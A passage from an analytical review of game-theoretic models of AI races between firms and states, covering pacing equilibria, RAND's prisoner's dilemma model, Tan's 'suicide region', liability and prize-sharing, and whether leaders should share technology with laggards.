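Greater danger can even prolong such a race. When firms already face a high risk of losing everything, their future is worth less to them, so they have less reason to avoid adding to the risk. How more dangerous technology affects a race therefore depends on whether stopping would end the danger or only keep it from growing.

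The proof of the ceiling also relies on each firm knowing that its rival's stop is final. If firms could restart, one might persuade its rival to stop before the ceiling by threatening to do so, but such threats could also keep both firms racing beyond it.

### Slowing down and speeding up again

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, and a firm's top development speed is 1. The firms face a hazard of λ while the more advanced one is above the threshold, and no danger otherwise. (The paper also allows the hazard to rise with distance from the threshold, but a constant hazard simplifies the arithmetic.) A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at the rate β.

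If both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they soon exceed the threshold and face the hazard λ. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their profit growth, and both firms are better off pacing if λ is larger than that. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they prefer pacing together to racing together if λ is above 0.5.

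A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm that is ahead of a rival that always races. With these numbers it equals 1. If the leader paces for a while instead of racing, its own profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally in both cases, so β does not affect the cutoff. When the hazard is above 1, the leader gains by pacing for a while even though its rival keeps racing.

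The table compares the payoffs when the firms start level at the threshold and discount the future at a rate of 3.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

These regions assume that each firm's speed depends only on the firms' current positions and the threshold. Letting firms also respond to past events does not help sustain permanent pacing. Firms could threaten to race forever after any breach, but that threat can sustain pacing only if pacing is at least as good for them as racing, which is the same condition as before.

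In this model, "low risk" means low compared with profits. The unit of time has no fixed length. If it is ten years, the firms in the table discount future profits at 30 per cent a year and can raise their own profits by 20 per cent a year at full speed. A hazard of 0.4 is then 4 per cent a year, which gives a 33 per cent chance of disaster after ten years of racing and 70 per cent after thirty.

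Pacing fails at that hazard because a firm that races gets at least 0.417, even if its rival races too, so no threat could make it accept the 0.400 it would get from pacing. More monitoring would not help, since both firms would prefer to race even if they trusted each other completely. The payoffs include only the firms' profits, so everybody else might take a very different view.

Faster progress on safety widens the range of hazards at which firms will pace, because they give up less growth by staying at the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper one from 1 to 0.4. Firms facing a hazard of 0.4 can then pace, whereas before they would only race.

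Stronger rivalry can also make pacing easier. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, so that each firm suffers more from its rival's progress, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because a mutual slowdown becomes more valuable and the firms have a way to arrange one. In the 2013 model, more enmity never makes the teams safer, because a team that dreads its rival's success can respond only by taking more risk. The effect of β is a limited exception to the general case for reducing rivalry, since a larger α, the reward for a firm's own progress, still makes pacing harder.

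Firms that watch each other may also cooperate in a more dangerous way. If they are patient enough, two firms can take turns racing and waiting, each threatening to race forever if the other breaks the pattern. Both then earn more than they would by pacing, but the first firm to race immediately crosses the safety threshold.

### What a leader has to give up

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and then both pace. The leader must therefore be willing to lose its lead. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, the leader is at the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader races, its payoff is 0.345 relative to its current profits. If it paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Pacing is worth 0.370 if the rival then paces as well, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to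 do after catching up.

Pacing is possible in this equilibrium only if the lead is small, because a leader that is far ahead can keep its advantage only by racing. With the same numbers, the leader prefers to race if its lead is more than about 0.29, or roughly three years of full-speed work if the unit of time is ten years. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, a larger lead makes the leader more careful about safety.

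The firms may also start too far above the threshold for a pause to be worthwhile to them. If they are level and both pause until safety catches up, they lose growth and remain in danger during the pause. At a hazard of 0.9, they prefer to keep racing if the pause would have to last more than about 0.12 units of time, or 15 months on the same scale. If they had started at the threshold, they would have been willing to pace for as long as necessary. This suggests that pacing agreements are much easier to keep if developers make them before their systems outrun the available safety methods.

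### Hidden development

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* first assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. It then adds a deployment lag, L, during which a firm's new model stays hidden. A firm that secretly races during this lag gets ahead by (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up, so the firm that cheated keeps its lead until there is a disaster.

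With the numbers above, the payoff from cheating is

1/(1.5 + λ) − exp(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

If L is 0, this is the payoff from racing together, 1/(2 + λ), because the rival responds at once. A longer lag raises the payoff from cheating. Firms keep pacing as long as cheating yields no more than 0.400, the payoff from pacing.

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61, and at a hazard of 0.6, a lag of up to about 0.09. If the unit of time is ten years, these limits are about six years at a hazard of 9 per cent a year and about ten months at 6 per cent. At 5 per cent, the lower cutoff, pacing cannot survive any lag. At 10 per cent or more, it can survive a lag of any length, because cheating is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if nobody ever responds.

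Transparency is therefore most important at intermediate levels of danger. A firm in that range can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. If this cuts the lag from a year to a month, it could make pacing possible at a hazard of 6 per cent a year. But firms might still race even with a very short lag, because joint racing remains an equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by slowing down alone.

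The calculation assumes that a hidden model is harmless until the firm deploys it. This may well be wrong for advanced AI, since a developer can use its most capable systems internally for months before releasing them. If hidden models were dangerous too, cheating should be less attractive, because it would put the cheat's own profits at risk sooner. But everyone else would also face the danger before they could see it.

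### Where the models are weakest

Everyone in both models knows the hazard rate, but real developers disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. In the market-share example from *Racing to Ruin*, suppose firm B thinks the hazard is half what firm A thinks it is. If A stopped at its own ceiling of 3.47, B would carry on alone to about 4.40. Knowing this, A might not stop at all. Evidence about the hazard that both firms accepted could then do more good than learning of each other's conduct sooner.

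In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is, and it rises at the same speed whatever they do. No existing test can measure precisely how capable an AI system can safely become. Pacing could also slow safety research if that research depends on having more capable systems to study, which would make pacing harder to sustain than it is in the model. It could instead speed the research up if firms that are pacing move people and chips into it, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

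The model's calculations about lags and trust cover only two firms, so they do not show how much trust a larger group would need. With more firms, each would have to watch several rivals, and the danger would remain if even one refused to stop. If each of four rivals independently has a 90 per cent chance of being rational, the chance that all four are is only 66 per cent.

### Two kinds of information

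These results may seem to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that teams are safer when they do not know how capable their rivals are. In their model, two evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities give up nearly all precautions, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* two firms in the same position may face no danger.

The difference is in what the players can do with the information. In the 2013 model, a team that sees a close rival can protect its chance of winning only by taking more risk. It can't offer to be careful if the other team is careful, because neither will see the other's choice in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see and respond to what their rivals do, so a firm knows that its rival may follow if it stops and retaliate if it cheats.

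The two results are therefore compatible. Information about rivals' capabilities is dangerous when players can respond only by cutting corners, but seeing how rivals behave is useful when players can hold back on the condition that their rivals do too.

The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* learn about each other's conduct by observing each other's capabilities over time, so they get both kinds of information at once. A developer that saw a single leaked test score late in a race would mostly learn how close its rival was, which is the situation Armstrong and colleagues warned about. Regular reports would also let it check whether the rival was keeping to an agreed pace.

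Firms may be able to check each other's pace without revealing how capable their systems are. To sustain pacing, each firm needs to know only whether its rival has gone faster than agreed, and an inspector could tell it yes or no. While both firms kept to the agreement, this would reveal little that they did not already know. If one broke it, the other would learn that it had been cheated but not how far behind it was.

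## Whether a rival's racing is a reason to race

Conditional restraint works only if the rival would respond to it. Many people who want their own country to race for AGI doubt that its rival would. They argue that the other side will keep racing regardless, so slowing down would let it win without making anyone safer.

### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasons for calling a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realise that "being months behind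 on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Each side would then want to break out of the treaty and would expect the other to do the same.

In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash, whom the same essay quotes, compared AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so two enemies can each keep the means to retaliate without attacking. Ash argued that building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that held back could not retaliate if its rival secretly finished first. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

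Politicians and think tanks make similar arguments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, which warned in October 2025 that if America stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps makes a different argument, that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

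Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, it will give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, it matters a great deal who that is, and the rival is racing or will race. Supporters often add that AI may soon speed up AI research, which could turn a short lead into an unbeatable one.

Someone can accept all this and still think AGI is very dangerous. Suppose a rival is certain to build it soon, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If joining the race doesn't change that risk, a country that joins gets an even chance of controlling the result without making anyone less safe. If the country is more careful than its rival, joining makes the world safer.

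### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the American policy research organisation RAND, tries to fit both sides of the debate into one small model. Two countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and receives a benefit A. The other receives a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

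The table shows one country's average payoff when A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | 4.4 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 7.6 − c | 6 − c |

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains 1.6, not counting the danger. In general, this gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is smaller than this gain, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, and a country does best to hold back if its rival does.

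But restraint is never the best reply to acceleration in this model, however large c is, because accelerating yields 6 − c and holding back yields only 4.4 − c. If one country accelerates, the other adds no danger by doing the same. A larger c only means that a country can be less sure of its rival's restraint and still do best by holding back. In the example, it should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 1.6/c, which is 80 per cent when c is 2 and 16 per cent when c is 10.

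Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one, and that this would change the game. Suppose c is 2 when one country accelerates and 4 when both do. Each country then gets 2 if both accelerate, while a country that holds back alone gets 2.4, so a rival's racing is no longer a reason to race.

They also study a version with many rounds, any of which may bring AGI, and in which the countries earn smaller returns from AI until it arrives. If c is 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but joint restraint can still be stable over many rounds if it earns each country more in the meantime than accelerating alone would. The difference has to be only about 0.03 a round when AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but 0.6 when the chance is 50 per cent. This supports Aschenbrenner's worry that a treaty would come under the most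 strain near the end. Holding back also probably doesn't earn more in the meantime, since companies usually make money by releasing better products sooner.

The requirement is easier to meet if the countries can punish each other. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, joint restraint only has to earn more per round than joint acceleration, because a country that cheats will face an accelerating rival from then on. Countries can only punish cheating they detect, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that they too could create conditions for cooperation.

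### How the cost of disaster can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. The RAND model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan models a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will keep racing.

Two states watch the value of a finished AGI, V, change over time until one of them deploys it. The AGI works with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. Deployment itself costs I. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

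- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the state that deploys first, and
- −(1 − π)D for the other.

A state deploys when the first payoff exceeds the second. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves πV > I. Each state therefore deploys once V exceeds I/π, however bad the disaster would be. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Suppose the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of working, deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs each state 100. A state will deploy once V passes 12.5. At that point its expected payoff is 10 − 20 − 10, or −20. Deploying first does not break even until V reaches

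(I + (1 − π)D)/π = 37.5.

Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". A state in this range expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose even more if its rival deploys first.

| Cost of disaster to each state | Value at which states deploy | Value at which deploying first breaks even | Value at which deployment benefits the two states together |
|---|---|---|---|
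| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

The region widens as disaster becomes more damaging because its upper edge rises while its lower edge stays fixed. The last column is higher still because its values include the damage to both states.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike survives. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −(1 − π)D, so nothing cancels, and a state strikes first only above the break-even value, which rises with D. This formalizes Ash's comparison.

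Tan expects that a "warning shot", an AI accident too small to end the race but large enough to frighten everyone, would not slow the rivals as some people hope. It would raise their estimates of D, which doesn't affect when they deploy. It could even speed them up if each state trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks that its own has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's only 75 per cent. Each also expects to reduce the risk of disaster by deploying first, so the value at which it deploys falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D then doubles to 200, that value falls to zero, and the states that most fear disaster would deploy soonest.

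But both states might also learn from an accident that their safety methods work less well than they thought. If each cut its estimate of π from 80 to 40 per cent, the value at which they deploy would double to 25. The break-even value would rise much more, to 175, so the suicide region would still grow. An accident could therefore delay deployment somewhat. Tan's analysis omits this effect because it considers only what the accident reveals about the size of the disaster.

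### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is a liability that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe AGI, so it does not cancel out. In the example, a liability of 100 raises the value at which states deploy to 37.5, the original break-even value. A liability of 200, twice the cost of a disaster to one state, raises it to 62.5, the best value for the two states together.

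Nobody could collect after a catastrophe, so the developer would have to put the money in a bond or an escrow account before deployment. Tan admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, but smaller sums would still help. The deposit could also be smaller than the formula suggests, because Tan's equation charges the liability only if the AGI fails, whereas in the text Tan proposes that a developer forfeit its deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not the AGI fails. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 20 deters uncertified deployment as much as a one in five chance of owing 100. A regulator could demand such a deposit from a company, but it is hard to see who could demand one from a superpower.

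The other remedy is to share the prize. If the runner-up gets a share k of the value of a working AGI, states deploy when V passes

I/((1 − 2k)π).

A share of 40 per cent raises this to 62.5 in the example. The leader and runner-up then both break even, so neither has a reason to rush to be first. The required share grows with the cost of disaster but never reaches one half. Unlike a deposit, the sharing happens after somebody has won, so the winner may refuse to pay, as with the windfall clause.

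### If both sides can wait

Tan's comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 to each state, V is 30, and each has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy. Tan's other numbers then give the following payoffs for one state.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −20 |
| **Deploy** | −6 | −13 |

This game is a stag hunt, as is every other point in the suicide region, because deploying first there is worth less than 0 by definition. A state should wait if it is more than 54 per cent sure that its rival will wait too. If the loss from a disaster doubles to 200, the required confidence falls to 21 per cent. A worse disaster therefore favours restraint, provided that it is possible for both states to wait. The cancellation effect correctly describes what a state should do if its rival is certain to deploy,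 as Tan's model assumes.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar point with a simpler model. It assumes that a state gains as much by winning with a safe superintelligence as it loses if its rival wins with one, and that nothing changes if neither builds it. If both states race, each has an even chance of winning, but the winner may lose control of its AI, which would be a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9. Joint restraint is worth 0 whatever the chance of disaster, while the other payoffs depend on that chance.

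| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | No confidence is enough |
| 10% | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | 100% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | −4.50 | −5.00 | 11% |

Restraint becomes the best reply to restraint only when the payoff from racing alone falls below 0. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, this happens when the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, this happens when the chance passes 1 per cent. The figure would be 50 per cent only if disaster were as bad as victory is good, so Ash's estimate implies that human extinction is no worse than that. But one commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who expected superintelligence to extend his own life might value victory very highly. If disaster were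 only twice as bad as victory is good, the crossover would be at 33 per cent.

The essay treats an agreement as feasible once the chance of disaster passes the crossover. This is optimistic, because just past that point, where the game has barely become a stag hunt, each side should hold back only if it is nearly certain the rival will too, as the last column shows. The essay acknowledges that verification would be the hard part.

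Its argument also does not answer Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret. In every row of the table, a state that knows its rival is racing does better to race. That would change only if joint racing became worse than holding back alone, which could happen if, as another comment suggests, the loser's AI might also cause a disaster. If each AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing one, two racers create a 36 per cent risk, and joint racing is worth −3.24, compared with −2.60 for holding back alone. With the other values unchanged, holding back is the better response to a racing rival once each AI's chance of causing a disaster exceeds about 11 per cent.

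### Changing the payoffs

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma that represents the view of supporters of racing, then revise it in two steps. The table shows what one country gets in each outcome.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporters' view** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting more risks** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
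| **After doubting the decisive advantage** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers that better control of AI would not remove. For example, a country that feared defeat might start a war to prevent it, or people might gradually hand power to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. Racing also leaves less time for safety research on each generation of systems. These are good reasons to regret a race, but they give neither country a reason to leave it, because racing still has the higher payoff whatever the other country does (1 rather than 0, or 4 rather than 3).

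The second revision lowers the payoff from racing when the rival does not. A system only slightly better than the rival's may not let its owner dominate anyone, and AI companies' current security would not stop a determined state from stealing the best models. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could preserve nuclear deterrence even against superintelligence. If he is right, losing the race would be much less frightening.

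Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer a dominant strategy. This is right in the strict sense, but in the last row a country gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not, and it still does better by racing if the rival races. Holding back is therefore as good as racing only if the country is certain that its rival will hold back too. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but the two outcomes are also tied in the ranking. If the payoff for racing alone fell to 2, perhaps because other countries would impose sanctions, holding back would be the better choice for a country that was more than 50 per cent sure of its rival's restraint.

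Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the same assumptions that make racing attractive also make it dangerous. For instance, if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers.

### A moratorium with cost thresholds

The model by Roussel and colleagues, in which states either race or pause, gives thresholds for how bad a disaster must be before a state pauses rather than races. In one case, the two states are equally capable, the winner gets everything, uncertainty is as low as before, and losing without a disaster has a payoff of 0.

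- **If the rival pauses,** racing raises a state's chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points, to 69.5 per cent, and the risk of disaster from zero to 12.3 per cent. Pausing is better if disaster is more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.
- **If the rival races,** pausing lowers the chance of a safe victory by 24.3 points and the risk of disaster by only 2.74 points. Pausing is better if disaster is more than about 8.9 times as bad as victory is good.

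Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust, and above 8.9, both pause whatever each expects the other to do. A fourth situation can arise when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused, and disaster is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because racing triples its chance of winning to 38 per cent.

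The second threshold matters because it gives a state a reason for restraint that doesn't require trusting its rival. But it depends on the model's odd treatment of a state that "pauses" against a racer, which still wins 18 per cent of the time, with perfectly safe AI. In effect, that state is developing AI very carefully. A state that really stopped would have no chance of winning, and its pause would leave the risk at 15 per cent. Racing would then be the best reply to a racer however bad a disaster would be, as in Tan's model.

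Roussel and colleagues think states are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome than they used to, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still be determined to win. The evidence gives little indication of whether leaders think a disaster would be 1.6 or 8.9 times as bad as victory would be good.

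### Why Tan and Fudenberg and Koh disagree

Tan finds that a worse disaster does not deter racing, whereas a higher hazard rate favours restraint in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. Disaster harms both players in all three models, so this shared harm cannot explain the difference.

The models' answers differ partly because they differ in which moves are final. In Tan's model, the final move is deployment, which creates all the danger at once and leaves the other state nothing to decide. In *Racing to Ruin*, the final move is stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, no choice of speed is final.

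Whether rivals can observe each other matters just as much. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because their rivals will see their restraint and respond to it. In Tan's comparison, a state that waits gets no such response because its rival deploys anyway.

These two assumptions determine whether a player can avoid the loss by holding back. In Tan's model, each state loses D no matter which state deploys an unsafe AGI, so waiting does not protect it. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has stopped can end the danger by stopping too, and a higher hazard gives it more reason to stop.

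The models give the same result when they share an assumption about the rival. In the earlier example from *Racing to Ruin* with a hazard of 1, a firm facing a rival that would never stop got 1.18 by racing and 0.74 by stopping. Doubling the hazard lowers these payoffs to 0.54 and 0.43, but racing remains better at any hazard, as in Tan's model. When joint waiting is possible, a worse disaster favours restraint in Tan's model too.

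One important exception is that the leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* will slow down for a while at a high enough hazard, even if its rival keeps racing, because the rival still needs time to reach dangerous capabilities. In Tan's model, the rival is ready to deploy at once, so states have no such interval.

The models also differ on whether it would help if developers cared more about other people. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could sustain pacing more easily if they counted the harm to others as well as their own lost profits. In Tan's model, a state that counted this harm would still deploy at the same moment, because the harm would add the same amount to both sides of its comparison.

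### Is the rival certain to race?

The case for racing is therefore strong if the rival will race whatever happens and a second racer adds little to the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is unrealistic for a country to be certain that its rival will race, and they do not say what it should do if it is. They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI between states was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This evidence counts against certainty that China will race, though a secret project would leave few public traces.

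A state's own racing can also make its rival more likely to race. In the 20 per cent row of the table from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a state should hold back only if it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will too. If it puts that chance at 40 per cent and cannot change it, racing is slightly better (−1.48 against −1.56). But if its own racing would cut the chance to 20 per cent, the payoff from racing falls to −1.64 and holding back is better. An official who treats the rival's choice as fixed could therefore start a race that neither side wanted.

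If monitoring showed a state that its rival was not about to deploy, Tan thinks the state could stop racing and prioritize safety. Near the end of a race, however, a state that is behind could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything, which could push it to deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, which makes losing less damaging.

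Threatening sabotage is a third option besides racing and agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a deterrence system called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. The threat lowers the payoff from racing unilaterally without requiring the rival to be trustworthy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could give safety researchers more time, but they doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make good targets, and better security could leave missiles as the only workable attack. Rivals would also have to judge correctly what was happening inside a data centre, since a state that wrongly believed its enemy was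 about to finish might bomb the data centre and start a nuclear war.

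## Whether a leader should share technology with a laggard

A leader could share technology with a rival instead of using sabotage to keep it from catching up. It might do so to make the rival less desperate, or in exchange for the rival's restraint. Two working papers from 2022 model these two reasons, and in both the size of the lead matters a great deal.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that race to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon, to gain a lasting advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. In each round, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology that it knows how to build. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that ruins both states, or achieve nothing. If the two states deploy different versions, the more powerful version gets the first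 chance to end the race. If the race continues, each state may move up a level before the next round.

Waiting makes the technology safer because a version is less dangerous the more a state knows beyond what that version requires. A state at level 2 can deploy a basic version that it understands well or a powerful one that it has only just learned to build. At level 3, it can win without risk.

The table gives an example based on the settings of one of the paper's diagrams. The leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and each has a 1 per cent chance per round of moving up.

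| Deployment | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, basic version | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Leader, basic version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Leader, powerful version | 14% | 11% | 75% |

The laggard is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win, but it may deploy anyway. Its payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. If it waits, it will probably lose. Deploying gives it a 3 per cent chance of gaining e and an 11 per cent chance of losing a further 1 − e. It therefore gambles when

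0.03e > 0.11(1 − e),

which means when e is above about 0.79. This shortcut treats defeat as certain for a laggard that waits, but solving the whole example gives the same threshold.

When e is 0.5, the leader deploys the basic version while the laggard waits, and the overall risk of disaster is 6.7 per cent in the safest equilibrium. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the basic version and the risk is 6.8 per cent. The increase is larger when states learn faster, because a leader that holds back then has a good chance of reaching the safe level before its rival catches up. When e is 0.3 and the other settings come from another of the paper's diagrams, the risk rises from 3.7 to 8.7 per cent if the laggard catches up.

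When e is 0.9, the laggard gambles and the risk is 41 per cent. If the laggard catches up, the risk falls to 6.8 per cent, because it can now use the basic version with a 1 per cent danger instead of 11. Even the leader's expected payoff rises slightly, from −0.51 to −0.49. The leader's chance of winning falls only from 48 to 47 per cent, and it is now much more likely to lose safely than to be ruined.

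A fierce laggard gambles only if it has a reasonable chance of success. If the basic version worked slightly less well, giving the laggard a 1 per cent chance of winning instead of 3, the laggard would wait even with an e of 0.9. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners far behind give up, and runners who are level have too much to lose by cheating, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

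In the 2013 model with public information, the closest races were the most dangerous. This model reverses that result because a state that draws level has learned how to compete more safely and has a fair chance of reaching level 3 first if it is patient. Stafford and colleagues find broadly similar results when no version is completely safe, when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when there are more than two racers.

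It would be risky to conclude that leaders should help hostile laggards, because laggards in the model catch up through their own research, in a single step, whereas real help might take a state only part of the way. Partial help could turn a laggard that was too weak to gamble into one strong enough to try. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders could make a race safer either by helping a frustrated laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But they think reducing enmity may be more effective, and it never increases the risk in their model.

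### Risk compensation

A leader that does not want to help its rival compete might still share ways to make the technology safer. This can backfire through risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each one becomes less dangerous.

In the example, two level states with an e of 0.5 both use the basic version, because the powerful one has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research reduces that chance to 4 per cent and both states learn the method, both switch to the powerful version, and the overall risk rises from 6.8 to 16 per cent. The next table shows the overall risk at different stages of this research.

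| Danger of the powerful version, per deployment | Overall risk, e = 0.5 | Overall risk, e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 7% | 6.8% | 27% |
| 4% | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Reducing the danger of the powerful version from 7 to 4 per cent more than doubles the risk between moderate rivals, because they had been avoiding that version and now start using it. Bitter rivals were already using it, so their risk falls by more than a third. The research would have to reduce the danger to below about 1.7 per cent to leave either pair better off than they were at 11 per cent.

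Stafford and colleagues conclude that it can be better for researchers to withhold a safety method until it is good enough to make a large difference. They also advise researchers to work on the less powerful version. If research halves the danger of that version, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, neither state changes its behaviour and the overall risk also halves, to 3.4 per cent.

The paper's real-world example is fully autonomous weapons. When it was published, the major military powers had refrained from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough to use. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar outcome for companies, whose AI systems are just as risky several years after a safety breakthrough as before it.

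How much this matters for AI depends on whether fear of accidents holds developers back. If they already deploy their most powerful system as soon as it works, they have little room to become more reckless, and better safety methods should reduce the risk. But if they are withholding dangerous systems, a modest improvement in those methods could do harm.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader might also share technology in return for a concession. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a trade like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and gets help with another.

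In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has everyday uses. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both know about, and the leader keeps the whole benefit of those only it knows about. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm.

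Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery, so its lead stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery and is therefore certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. If the laggard starts research or the leader fails to share, they race from then on.

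The pact enforces itself because sharing technology keeps the laggard from falling further behind, so its threat to rejoin the race remains credible. If the leader instead paid its rival money to stay out, it would pull steadily further ahead until it no longer feared a race, and would then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing while it was still a threat, so the leader would have no reason to begin paying. Stafford and Trager find that this problem arises when discoveries come quickly. When they come slowly, payments can last long enough to be worthwhile, and in some cases they work where sharing technology does not.

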